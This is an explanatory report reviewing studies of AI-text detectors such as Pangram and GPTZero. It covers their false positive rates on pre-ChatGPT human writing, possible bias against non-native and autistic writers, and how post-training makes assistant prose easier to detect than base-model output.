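Very Fine Print's pseudonymously written *Scanning for Pangram errors* tested the opposite worry, that Pangram passes old books only because it has memorised them. The author bought 45 old books that appeared to have no digital edition, scanned them, and ran the text through Pangram in 8,029 segments of about 359 words each. If Pangram relied on memorisation, it should have flagged many of these books. It labelled one segment as AI and three as AI-assisted. Tables invented by the scanning software, itself an AI system, caused all four labels.

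Very Fine Print's result is hard to reconcile with a figure of 44% for *Moby-Dick*. It suggests that Pangram can classify an old book as human without having seen it, so Brinsa's total needs an explanation specific to Melville's novel or to how Brinsa tested it. Submitting less famous books by Melville in blocks of the same size would test whether memorisation is responsible. If it is, Pangram should flag far fewer of those blocks.

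Passage length may also matter. The anonymous report *Is Pangram useful?* (2026) tested Pangram on English translations of Thomas Aquinas, chosen for their rigid structure and low perplexity. Pangram flagged 13 of 271 passages that averaged 36 words, or 4.8%, but only 1 of 150 that averaged 94 words. For comparison, the report also tested 109 tweets by the pseudonymous writer Roon, which were chosen for their high perplexity and were about as long as the shortest Aquinas passages. Pangram flagged 2 of them, or 1.8%. The lower rate for the tweets fits the dull-writing claim, but with so few flags the difference could easily be due to chance.

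Writers continue to find their own books flagged. Zeale reported that in March 2026 the British author Adam Kay posted that an AI checker, which he did not name, had flagged 29.7% of the text of his nearly ten-year-old book. Some writers took results like this as a hint that AI companies had trained models on their work, but a flag is poor evidence of that, because a human text can get a high score without any model having seen it, as the TOEFL essays probably did.

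### Thirteen detectors on the same manuscripts

*Style as a Confound* compares two versions of the same document, whereas Liang and colleagues compared different groups of writers. Its researchers obtained 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English speakers from a professional editing service, along with native-speaking editors' corrected versions. The manuscripts were mostly academic papers and application essays. About 105,000 dated from 2018 to 2022, and the researchers treated those as free of AI text.

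On these earlier manuscripts, the false positive rates of the 13 detectors ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. Six of them illustrate the spread:

| Detector | How it works | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Average probability of the words | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Compares the text's probability with that of alternative wordings | 25.2% | 31.6% |
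| Binoculars | Perplexity relative to cross-perplexity | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI's 2019 detector | Trained | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | Trained | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| MAGE | Trained | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The most extreme rates reflect the choice of threshold as much as the detectors themselves. The researchers converted each detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged everything above 0.5. For the log-likelihood detector, their formula puts the cut-off at an average log-probability of −5, or a perplexity of about 148. The human answers that Baidya and colleagues measured had median perplexities between 25 and 47, depending on the model, so this cut-off would flag almost any ordinary prose. A lower perplexity cut-off would have produced fewer false positives but missed more machine text.

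The near-zero rate for Binoculars may also be unreliable, because the study's formula flags a text when a ratio is above 1, while in the original detector a low ratio indicates machine writing. The rate is meaningful only if the researchers inverted the ratio before applying the formula.

The trained detectors already give probabilities between 0 and 1, so the researchers did not have to rescale their scores. But these detectors' rates still ranged from 17% to 93%, so training on examples does not guarantee fair results on non-native academic prose. The rates are approximate because the study's tables disagree for some detectors. For example, one table gives MAGE's rate on the originals as 21.9% instead of 16.7%.

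The researchers also compared each manuscript's score before and after editing, so the effect doesn't depend on where the cut-off lies. MAGE's average score fell by 0.13 after editing. It tended to fall further when the editor had changed more, dropping by 0.03 in the most lightly edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 in the most heavily edited fifth. MAGE seems to have treated something about the unedited prose as a sign of AI, even though a person had written both versions.

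The detectors based on word statistics, by contrast, gave the edited versions slightly higher AI scores. Edited essays became less likely to be flagged in the study by Liang and colleagues, but the editing there was different. They used ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary, which makes words harder to predict. A professional editor mostly corrects grammar, punctuation and awkward phrasing, and correct English is usually easier to predict than English with mistakes. *Style as a Confound* tentatively suggests the same explanation. A narrow vocabulary lowers perplexity but errors raise it, so non-native writing is not always more predictable than native writing.

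Most of these changes were small, and they reached the usual thresholds for practical importance in only 7 of the 13 detectors. The study also included no AI-written manuscripts, so it can't show how well any of the detectors separate human from machine writing. Style did affect the score even when the author and content stayed the same. But the detectors differed in which style they scored as more like AI, so they can't all be measuring the same kind of dullness.

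### Autistic writers

Several autistic writers have reported being falsely accused of using AI, and one student blamed the "formulaic" nature of her own prose. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, used about 60,000 Reddit posts to test for such a bias in a trained detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to identify GPT-2 output. They compared posts from 13 forums for autistic people with posts from 12 general forums that had a similar style.

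The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. The autism forum posts were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so Chambers and Kelley repeated the test on about 33,000 posts cut to 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%, a statistically significant difference of about five extra false flags per 1,000 posts.

Predictable writing does not appear to explain the gap. Perplexity and burstiness (here, variation in sentence length) were about the same in both groups, if anything slightly higher in the posts from the autism forums, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for both. Either the detector was responding to some other feature of the prose, or the groups differed in another way, such as topic. Chambers and Kelley mention descriptions of autistic language as both repetitive and idiosyncratic, two tendencies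 that could cancel out in an average.

The groups were only approximate because anyone can post in either kind of forum. Some recent posts may also contain AI text. The test covered a single detector, which is now seven years old. *Style as a Confound* tested a version of the same OpenAI detector, which flagged 93% of manuscripts, compared with fewer than 2% of these Reddit posts. The two studies used different kinds of writing and different set-ups, so they don't show which difference mattered most. A false positive rate measured on one kind of writing can't be assumed to hold for another.

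### English learners and a detector built for their exam

Jiang and colleagues (2024) found no evidence that their near-perfect detectors for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for applicants to graduate school, were biased against non-native speakers. Yet Schnell notes that the detectors' features included perplexity, the measure central to the problem with the TOEFL essays.

The results are compatible because whether a perplexity score counts as low depends on the texts it is compared with. Suppose, using invented numbers, that native speakers' web articles typically have a perplexity of 40, learners' exam essays 20, and ChatGPT's answers to the same exam 10. A developer who compares ChatGPT only with web articles might set the threshold at 25, which would flag the typical learner's essay. A developer with real exam essays could set it at 15 and flag very few learners' essays,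 while still catching most of ChatGPT's answers. Jiang and colleagues combined perplexity with other linguistic features, but the example shows how the same measure can be unfair in one detector and not in another.

The GRE detectors had the advantage of a standardised exam and a large collection of test-takers' essays. A teacher who pastes an essay into a general-purpose detector usually doesn't know whether its developers had comparable writing to train it on.

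## Ordinary human writing from before ChatGPT, run through trained detectors

The leading commercial AI text detectors flag very few product reviews, résumés, school essays and web pages written before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, in some tests only about 1 in 10,000. If they reacted to dull prose, they would flag many more. Very few people wrote with language models before ChatGPT, so nearly every flag on these older texts is a mistake. Open-source detectors, which anyone can download, make far more of these mistakes.

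### How developers train a detector to discount dullness

Pangram Labs published an unusually detailed account of an early version of its detector, Pangram. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, started with about 28 million human texts from 2021 or earlier, more than half of them reviews. If they had simply trained a detector to separate these from an equal number of AI texts, and the human texts were mostly short reviews while the AI texts were mostly long essays, the detector could have succeeded by measuring length. It would then have mistaken a human essay for AI writing.

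Emi and Spero instead paired each human text in the training set with a "synthetic mirror", an AI text on the same subject and of about the same length. They mirrored a review by asking a language model to review the same business with the same star rating and word count. They mirrored an essay by having the model suggest a title for it, then write a new essay under that title. Sometimes they supplied the original's opening sentences so that the model would continue in a similar style. They removed giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay", because otherwise the detector would have learned to rely only on those.

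Mirroring stops a detector from treating a dull subject as a sign of AI, because for every human review of a car park there is an AI review of the same car park. But if the AI texts are usually worded more blandly than the human ones, blandness is still a useful clue, and a detector that relies on it will wrongly flag the blandest human texts.

Emi and Spero then ran the partly trained detector on the rest of their human texts and picked out up to 10,000 in each genre that it had wrongly flagged. They made mirrors for these texts, added both to the training set, and trained the detector again. This is called hard negative mining. Pangram describes its hard negatives as human writing that is "stylistically formal or repetitive".

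An invented example shows why this should help. Suppose the training set has 1,000 human reviews, 100 of them bland, and 1,000 AI mirrors, 600 of them bland. A bland review in this set has an 86% chance of being AI-written, so blandness is a strong sign of AI. Now add 1,000 bland human reviews that the detector wrongly flagged, and their 1,000 mirrors, 900 of them bland. The set now has 1,100 bland human reviews and 1,500 bland AI ones, and the chance falls to 58%. Blandness is now a weak sign of AI, so the detector has to rely on other differences between bland human reviews and bland AI ones.

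In Emi and Spero's tests on human texts kept out of training, hard negative mining cut the false positive rate from 2.29% to 0.02%. Before mining, the detector flagged 5.3% of Wikipedia articles, 1.5% of creative writing and 0.6% of news articles. The dull-writing claim would predict the higher rate for Wikipedia than for creative writing, but not the low rate for news. After mining, all three rates were 0.05% or lower. Adding more randomly chosen examples helped much less, because the detector could already classify most texts easily.

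They also left emails out of training, to test whether the improvement would carry over to an unfamiliar genre. The false positive rate on emails was 6.6% before mining, and the report gives two figures for the rate afterward, 0.8% and 0.00%. The lower figure may be for a later version of the detector trained on emails.

*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives Pangram 4, the current version, a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or about 1 in 24,000, and a false negative rate of 0.34%. According to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, the company measured the first rate on a million English samples from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, and the second on about 520,000 AI texts from 26 models. The technical report also gives an AUROC of 0.9916, which must come from different texts or a different score, because a detector with those two error rates would have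 an AUROC of at least 0.996.

### Reviews, résumés and novels

All of those figures come from the company that sells the detector. Jabarian and Imas of the University of Chicago, who declare no conflicts of interest, ran an independent test in 2025. They collected 1,992 human texts in six genres, all written before 2020, and had four language models write counterparts with similar content and length. They tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, and an open-source one built on the language model RoBERTa.

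At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human texts, OriginalityAI flagged 0.11% and GPTZero flagged 0.71%. Pangram's true false positive rate may be above zero, since a detector with a rate of 0.15% would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of 1,992 texts. At the same threshold, Pangram missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI texts, depending on the model that wrote them, so it did not avoid false positives by rarely flagging anything.

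Jabarian and Imas also broke the results down by genre. For this they gave each detector the threshold that best separated human from AI texts in that genre. The percentages are false positive rates:

| Human texts | Average words | Pangram | OriginalityAI | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 novel excerpts | 967 | 0.00% | 0.25% | 0.45% | 53% |
| 192 résumés | 790 | 0.00% | 0.13% | 0.00% | 69% |
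| 300 news articles | 460 | 0.08% | 0.26% | 1.00% | 78% |
| 200 blog posts | 199 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.50% | 65% |
| 100 restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.75% | 2.18% | 1.00% | 52% |
| 200 Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.50% | 1.70% | 2.38% | 31% |

Pangram had no false positives at a threshold of 0.5, but it has some here because the best threshold for the short reviews was extremely low (0.002 for restaurant reviews).

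Résumés are among the most formulaic documents that people write, yet Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. The commercial detectors did worst on reviews, which were also the shortest texts. Pangram flagged 1.9% of Amazon reviews and 2.5% of restaurant reviews under 50 words, while GPTZero flagged about 3% of each. Length probably explains this better than dullness, because a short text gives a detector less evidence, though a very short review may also be very predictable.

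In one respect, the human texts were duller than the AI ones. Jabarian and Imas calculated the type–token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. On average, the AI versions had a higher ratio for every genre and every model. For news articles, the ratio was 0.62 for the human texts and 0.70 for those by Claude Opus 4. A detector that treated repetitive vocabulary as a sign of AI would have tended to rate the human texts as more likely to be AI-written.

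The RoBERTa detector did far worse than the commercial detectors. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 95% of the human texts. It was trained on output from GPT-2, a 2019 model, so its training data included nothing like the output of the four newer models. In several genres its AUROC was below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

The commercial results might also overstate the detectors' accuracy. All the human texts came from public datasets, and Emi and Spero had used Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Project Gutenberg books in their own 2024 benchmark. If Pangram was trained on some of the same texts, labelled "human", it would do well on them. A smaller test in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) has the same weakness. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 200 human texts, but these came from RAID, a well-known public benchmark. Private documents make a better test because developers can easily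 train on a public benchmark once it is released, as Pangram itself warns.

### Private admissions essays

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) analysed 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, submitted between 2020 and 2025. Each included at least five essays of 250 to 500 words. A detector company is unlikely to have had these essays, apart from any that applicants put online themselves.

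The researchers ran the essays through GPTZero and Pangram 3.1. Both detectors can label a text "mixed" as well as "AI" or "human". The table gives the share of essays flagged each year:

| Year submitted | Pangram: "AI" | Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | GPTZero: "AI", high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| 2021 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 2022 | 0.1% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 7.4% | 27.5% | 9.0% |
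| 2024 | 17.8% | 40.7% | 21.9% |
| 2025 | 23.2% | 34.5% | 29.4% |

ChatGPT came out one day before the 2022 deadline, so the first three rows are almost entirely false positives.

These results are hard to explain if detectors respond only to dullness. Only one essay prompt changed substantially over the period, so if stock phrases about leadership and public service triggered flags, the detectors would have flagged many essays in 2020 too. Some applicants may have imitated ChatGPT's style without using it, but imitation would have had to spread very fast to raise the share of essays Pangram flagged from 1 in 1,000 to almost 1 in 4 within three years.

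Pangram's "mixed" label is much less reliable than its "AI" label. Counting "mixed" as a flag raises Pangram's false positive rate at least tenfold, and a person who submits several texts is more likely to have at least one wrongly flagged. Pangram labelled at least one essay "AI" for 0.5% of 2022 applicants, but "AI" or "mixed" for 11.9%. Published error rates often leave out the "mixed" label. Epoch AI, for example, counted only an outright "AI" verdict as a flag when it ran 495 human passages through three detectors.

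The researchers also found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants. Liang and colleagues had found a higher rate for English learners' essays in 2023, using older detectors. The Pangram results are more independent than the GPTZero results, because GPTZero gave Isley and colleagues free access to its detector.

But formulaic material around an essay did affect the verdicts. Before the main analysis, the researchers removed headers, personal details and the wording of the questions. This changed the labels of 1,015 essays, 865 of which had previously been labelled "AI". Someone who pastes in a whole document, including the cover sheet, may therefore get more false positives than these tables suggest.

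In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, the teacher of a course on digital communication reports testing Pangram on 278 reading responses that students wrote before ChatGPT. Pangram rated all of them human. The students had posted the responses on public wiki pages, however, so they are more likely than the admissions essays to overlap with Pangram's training data.

### Web pages from before 2022

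Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, tested a much wider range of writing. They used Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, to estimate how much online text involves AI. To measure false positives, they took 20,100 pages, 670 drawn at random from each of 30 snapshots taken between 2019 and 2021. Pangram 4 flagged 2 of them, even with "mixed" verdicts counted as flags.

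The researchers also ran a smaller, open-source detector from Pangram Labs on the same pages. It flagged 1,593 of them, or 7.9%, but neither of the two that Pangram 4 had flagged. So two trained detectors from the same company can have false positive rates that differ by a factor of about 800 on identical texts. Pangram gave the researchers free credits for its commercial detector, but had no say in their decisions and did not review the work before release.

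The researchers chose the open-source detector's threshold to give a false positive rate of 1% on English benchmark texts, but the rate was 4.5% on web pages entirely in English and 28.5% on pages that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered on particular websites, which led Visokay and colleagues to suspect that the detector was reacting to site templates, not to what people had written. Templates are repetitive, so this gives the dull-writing claim some support, though only for this detector.

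Visokay and colleagues also ran Binoculars on the same data, which allows a more direct test of predictable wording. Binoculars compares a text's perplexity with the perplexity expected from its context. Across about 1.77 million English and partly English pages from before 2022, both detectors flagged the same 5,278. If their mistakes were independent, they would both have flagged about 5,422. The trained detector was therefore no more likely to flag human pages that Binoculars had flagged as predictable than other human pages.

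The two detectors also made their mistakes in different places:

| Human-written pages in English | Open-source Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial sites (.com) | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Government sites (.gov) | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| University sites (.edu) | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |

Government and university sites presumably contain more formal and conventional prose than commercial ones. Binoculars flagged them more often, as the dull-writing claim predicts, but the trained detector flagged them less often. Binoculars made most of its mistakes on short pages and the trained detector on long ones, which reduces the overlap between their mistakes and could hide a weak connection. But if predictable wording were the main cause of both detectors' mistakes, the overlap should still have been well above chance.

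### A perfect score on student essays

Pangram has also tested its detector on school essays, which teachers often want written to a formula. The company reports that Pangram 4 flagged none of the 25,996 essays in PERSUADE 2.0, a public collection of student writing that includes essays by English learners and students with disabilities.

In *Pangram is not an oracle* (2026), the computational linguist Emily Bender argues that perfect results usually mean something is wrong with a test, such as test texts having ended up in the training data. Bender also objects that Pangram's case studies report only one kind of error at a time. The student-essay test covers only human writing, while another covers only the output of Google's Gemini models. A program could therefore get a perfect score on either test by giving every text the same label.

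If Pangram 4 really does flag 1 in 24,000 human texts, it should flag about one essay in a collection of this size and has roughly a one-in-three chance of flagging none, so the perfect score is not suspicious in itself. Possible overlap with the training data is a more serious concern. Emi and Spero listed PERSUADE among the sources of their 2024 benchmark, so the company had access to at least some of these essays two years before it released Pangram 4. Unless Pangram kept them out of training, the result is weak evidence of how the detector would treat a new student's essay.

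Other tests largely answer this objection. Pangram made very few mistakes on the private admissions essays and on Very Fine Print's scans of old books that appeared to have no digital edition. Those results support a false positive rate of around 1 in 1,000 or better on unfamiliar text, but they can't confirm the rate of 1 in 24,000 from the company's test on public web pages. The independent study of web pages found a rate of about 1 in 10,000, but Pangram may have trained on some of those pages too.

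Bender is right that a false positive rate means little without a false negative rate, but the low false positive rates don't come from detectors that rarely flag anything. Jabarian and Imas measured both rates on matched texts, and in *Synthetic Sources?* the detectors that labeled all 200 human texts as human also flagged all 200 AI texts.

Pangram's false negative rate varies much more between tests than its false positive rate. Visokay and colleagues' figures imply that Pangram 4 missed about 13% of AI texts from the RAID benchmark, many of which were written by models from around 2023. That is nearly 40 times the company's headline rate of 0.34%. Pangram 4 missed 29% of AI texts in a collection of other languages. A teacher or editor who wants to avoid false accusations can take some comfort from these results, but they are a poor basis for assuming that every unflagged text is human.

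Pangram's own figures by genre also fit poorly with the claim that detectors detect only dull writing. For version 3.1, Pangram reports no false positives among 11,652 pages of technical documentation for Amazon's cloud services, and false positive rates of 0.10% for recipes and 3.50% for poetry. Most people would call software manuals duller than poems, though poems can be short, and many amateur ones rely on familiar rhymes. The documentation may also resemble texts that Pangram used in training.

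Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* says the company's detector works best on longer and less formulaic texts, which suggests that dull writing still contributes to some of its remaining errors.

### Human writing since 2022

All of these tests use old texts because nobody can be sure that a large collection of recent writing is free of AI. Emi and Spero stopped at 2021 for the same reason when they gathered human texts for training. As people read more AI prose, some may adopt its vocabulary and rhythms. A detector trained on older human texts might then flag people who have never used AI, and a test on reviews from 2015 would not reveal these errors.

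Researchers can get around this by asking people to write under supervision. Visokay and colleagues describe a 2026 benchmark, AITDNA, for which recruited writers produced 95 essays and scientific texts without AI and 258 with it. Collections like this can show whether detectors have become seriously unreliable on current human prose, but 95 texts are far too few to measure a very low error rate. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its false positive rate could be as high as 3%. To confirm a rate no higher than 1 in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 supervised texts without a single flag. They could use exam answers typed on computers without internet access.

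## The same language models before and after post-training

The leading detectors rarely flag human writing, but that could be true whether they detect something common to all text from language models or only the style of the assistants that most people use. Base models help separate these explanations because their output is machine-written, like ChatGPT's, but lacks an assistant's style. Pangram and GPTZero miss most of this output, so they are not detecting machine origin itself.

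### Three continuations of the same opening

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, took the openings of 500 human texts, 100 each from college essays, news articles, scientific abstracts, short stories and opinion pieces. Nearly all the texts predate ChatGPT. For each opening, the researchers compared the original author's continuation with one by a base model and one by the post-trained version of the same model. They used eight such pairs, including versions of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen.

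The base model had to continue the opening. The post-trained model instead received an instruction, such as to write a news article about the same events, beginning with the same words. The researchers removed the shared opening before running any detector. They kept only machine continuations whose length was within 20% of the human continuation's.

Base models sometimes repeat themselves endlessly or drift into nonsense, and a detector might react to these faults. The researchers therefore filtered out such continuations and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, to rank the rest by how free they were of these faults.

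Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained output but only 9.2% of the base output. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. A detector that responded to machine origin itself would have flagged both outputs at similar rates.

Fast-DetectGPT was the only one of the study's seven detectors that did not flag post-trained output more often than base output. Anand and colleagues call it unreliable because it also flagged more human text. But in their tests it told human and post-trained text apart with 87.5% accuracy, better than Binoculars (81.5%), which did flag post-trained output more often. Fast-DetectGPT's method may partly explain why it did not. It compares a text's words with alternatives that a language model might have chosen. A language model did choose the words of base output, so they may look machine-like on this measure even when the style seems human. Binoculars makes a similar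 comparison, so the two detectors' thresholds may matter too.

The different prompts could also have caused some of the gap. To check, the researchers gave both versions of three models the same raw opening. The detection rate was still higher for the post-trained version, by 51 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 31 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 90 for Gemma 2 9B. Prompting therefore explains part of the gap for at least some models, but not all of it. The comparison is imperfect because post-trained models wrote much worse when they had to continue raw text.

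Quality is harder to rule out as an explanation. In a separate comparison on 50 openings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the post-trained continuation more fluent than the base one 94% of the time and more relevant 97% of the time. Detectors might classify a base model's text as human because it is awkward or wandering. But they flagged the more fluent text, which fits poorly with the complaint that the giveaways of AI are only signs of bad writing.

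### Recycled phrases

Anand and colleagues also measured how much of each continuation already existed elsewhere. They built a searchable collection of about 600 billion tokens of text, nearly all from before 2023, and looked for strings of words that appeared in it exactly. The table gives the share of words that fell within a matching string of at least ten words:

| Genre | Human | Base model | Post-trained model |
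|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 64.7% | 37.5% | 23.7% |
| Short stories | 67.6% | 26.4% | 11.8% |
| College essays | 51.7% | 12.6% | 8.0% |
| News articles | 55.0% | 25.0% | 12.0% |
| Opinion pieces | 18.5% | 8.0% | 4.5% |

The human figures are inflated because the collection includes the sources of many of the human texts, such as Reddit stories and an archive of student essays, so some texts must have matched copies of themselves. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of machine text in the same way. Post-trained models reused the fewest strings in every genre.

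The detectors generally flagged the post-trained output most and the human texts least. If they were flagging recycled phrases, they should have done the reverse. This does not show that assistant prose is original, because a phrase can appear in thousands of chatbot answers without appearing in anything from before 2023, and exact matching is only one way to measure recycling.

### How post-training narrows a model's prose

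A base model spreads its probability over the many ways people might continue a passage. Post-training narrows that range. Developers typically start by training the model on examples of good answers. Then they have people or other models compare answers, and adjust the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. Anand and colleagues describe the material for this training as "helpful, polished, structured, and rater-preferred", a much narrower range of writing than the web.

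A little mathematics shows how a mild preference can become a strong habit. In the usual formulation of preference training, the ideal model gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the original model) × exp(r/β),

where r is the score that raters would give the answer, and β controls how closely the new model must stay to the original. Suppose the original model opens 20% of its answers with a tidy one-sentence summary, and raters score those answers one point higher than the rest. If β is 0.25, training multiplies the weight of each such answer by exp(4), or about 55. The summary then opens 93% of answers. Raters judge answers one or two at a time, so they have no chance to object that thousands of answers begin the same way.

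The resulting style combines polished phrasing, hedges, affirming remarks and a very regular structure. None of these is unusual in human prose, but the combination can still reveal that a model wrote the text. Suppose that five independent habits each appear in 20% of human texts and 93% of an assistant's. The assistant's texts are then more than 2,000 times as likely as human texts to contain all five, although each habit alone is weak evidence.

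Anand and colleagues could not say which part of post-training produces the style. It might come from the example answers, raters' preferences, safety policies or formatting conventions. But they found that removing the style inside a model usually makes detectors flag its output less often.

### Base output is detectable too

Pangram has a low detection rate for base model output, but one detector's failure cannot establish that such output is almost indistinguishable from human writing, as the theorem about total variation distance implies.

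*Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (Basani and Chen, 2025) introduces DivEye, a detector that can recognise text from base models. DivEye uses GPT-2 to calculate how surprising each word of a text is, then summarises the results in nine statistics, including the average surprise, how much it varies, and how abruptly it changes from one word to the next. A trained classifier uses these statistics to judge whether the text is AI-generated.

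Basani and Chen tested DivEye on eight variants of OLMo 3 7B, a model whose developers published versions from each stage of training. They trained one detector on human text and three quarters of the output from all eight variants, then tested it on the rest. It classified the base model's output with 97.3% accuracy and made no mistakes on some of the post-trained variants. They concluded that post-training makes text slightly easier to detect by constraining what a model writes. In another test, DivEye detected 96% to 99% of texts by Falcon 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 XL.

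Some of this success may come from faults in the base output. Basani and Chen describe no filter like the one in the Anand study, and they varied the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. When those settings allow little randomness, base models often repeat the same text over and over. DivEye also flagged nearly all samples of random words and of repeated keywords, so it does react to text that no competent writer would produce.

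A more direct comparison comes from Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, who trained small detectors on human text and the output of one model at a time. They used the RAID benchmark, which includes a model called MPT both before and after post-training as a chatbot. The table gives the share of each model's texts that each detector caught:

| Detector trained on | GPT-2 (base) | MPT (base) | MPT-chat | Llama-chat |
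|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (base) | 100% | 97% | 78% | 74% |
| MPT (base) | 85% | 99% | 42% | 47% |
| MPT-chat | 46% | 66% | 100% | 97% |
| Llama-chat | 55% | 41% | 90% | 100% |

The detectors wrongly flagged between 3% and 12% of human texts. Each caught at least 99% of the output of the model it was trained on, whether or not that model had been post-trained. The detector trained on base MPT wrongly flagged 3% of human texts, so base MPT's output must have been very different from the benchmark's human writing.

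The results also depend more on post-training than on which model the text came from. A detector trained on Llama-chat caught 90% of MPT-chat's output, even though different companies developed the two chatbots. It caught only 41% of base MPT's output. The detector trained on base MPT missed more than half of MPT-chat's output, although MPT-chat is the same model after further training.

Commercial detectors probably miss base-model text for the same reason. Their makers train them mainly on text from assistants, which produce most of the machine text that customers want to catch. Base models are harder to use, and few people submit their output as homework. If companies trained their detectors on enough base-model text, the detectors would probably catch much more of it.

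### The arrival of GPT-5.4

New assistants can also have styles that a detector has not learned, but GPT-5 did not appear to cause this problem for Pangram's detector. On the day OpenAI released the model in August 2025, Emi (2025) announced in *Do AI Detectors Work Against GPT-5?* that the detector identified more than 99.8% of GPT-5's text without having trained on any.

Ren and colleagues had several models, including GPT-5.4 (released on March 5, 2026), rewrite 100 abstracts of scientific papers from 2010. Each model summarised an abstract, wrote a new one from the summary and checked the grammar. The researchers did not ask for anything that might help the text escape detection. Pangram 3.2, the current version at the time, labelled 66% of GPT-5.4's abstracts as fully human, but it made no mistakes on the human abstracts and almost none on those by older models.

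Scientific abstracts may be hard for detectors. In the tests by Anand and colleagues, Pangram's accuracy was 60% on abstracts and at least 98% on everything else, though abstracts had little weight in the overall average. But that difficulty cannot explain why Pangram 3.2 detected the older models' abstracts and missed GPT-5.4's.

Pangram's own test gave a very different result. *Does Pangram work on GPT-5.4?* (Masrour, 2026) reported on the test the day after the release, and Ren and colleagues give the company's figure as 99.5% of GPT-5.4 texts detected. They suggest that their abstracts may have been shorter than Pangram's test texts, or that their prompt may have produced text unlike anything in Pangram's training data. Both results could be right, in which case a single detection rate for a model is a poor guide to how well a detector will do on a particular kind of writing.

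When Pangram later announced version 3.3, it said that its detector had wrongly labelled some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human, and that the update aimed to correct this for GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.7. Ren and colleagues found that version 3.3.2, released in May, did much better on GPT-5.4's abstracts.

Both companies have since replaced the detectors in these tests. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* describes Pangram 4 as six times larger than its predecessor. Napier's *GPTZero vs Pangram* reports that GPTZero released version 5.0b on November 4, 2026. The exact rates may therefore be out of date, but each new language model could cause the same delay.

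How long the delay matters depends on how much a new model resembles older ones. Ren and colleagues also trained detectors on single sentences from rewritten abstracts. The detectors nearly always caught at least 89% of sentences from the model they had been trained on, but one trained on Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of those from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Detectors transferred better between versions of Google's Gemini. In general, the harder it was to tell two models' sentences apart, the better a detector trained on one did on the other (a correlation of 0.76).

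Changes in human writing also caused errors. A detector trained on human abstracts from 2010 correctly labelled 86% of human sentences from that year but only 73% of those from 2020, which were less like the sentences in its training set.

*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* reports a similar problem across datasets. Its detectors used 30 measurable features of language and did nearly as well as the leading entries on one benchmark, but they did much worse on unfamiliar genres and models. The features that mattered most also differed between benchmarks.

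### Is assistant style just dullness?

Someone who thinks detectors only detect dull writing could accept all of this and reply that assistant style is a kind of dullness. Post-trained prose is more regular than base output, and detectors flag it more. On this view, detectors flag base models less because they reproduce more of the variety of human writing.

That explanation fits the comparison between base and post-trained output, but not the errors of the detectors trained on base MPT. If those detectors had learned to recognise dull prose, they should have caught MPT-chat's more regular output at least as easily as base MPT's, but they missed 58% of it. The explanation also doesn't account for Pangram's improvement on GPT-5.4 between March and May. The model's abstracts had not become duller in that time, but Pangram had updated its detector.

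Even a detector that measures only predictability can avoid mistaking dull writing for machine writing. DivEye, one such detector, trained on some provisions from American contracts and then classified others from the same collection with 99.5% accuracy, although contracts are highly formulaic. When Basani and Chen told GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B to avoid clichés, common phrases and predictable completions, DivEye still detected 92% of GPT-4o's texts and 91% of Llama's.

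These results support the narrower explanation that trained detectors recognise the styles of the models they learned from, and of models that write similarly. Some features of those styles are dull, so a person who writes like an assistant may be more likely to be falsely accused. But bland prose that does not resemble an assistant's should be fairly safe, which would explain why the best detectors flag so few old résumés and news reports.

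The same explanation largely undermines the claim that text contains no usable signal. Researchers could detect the output of base models, chatbots and recent assistants, but only after training detectors on suitable examples. A "human" label may therefore mean only that the text does not resemble the output of any model the detector has learned to recognise.

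## Machine imitations of named authors

If detectors pick up only dull writing, machine prose with a distinctive style should pass as human. In 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested something close to this by having language models imitate particular authors. Three commercial detectors still caught between 82% and 90% of the imitations. Most of those that Pangram and GPTZero missed were scientific prose, which is not an especially distinctive kind of writing.

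### Ninety-nine authors and three detectors

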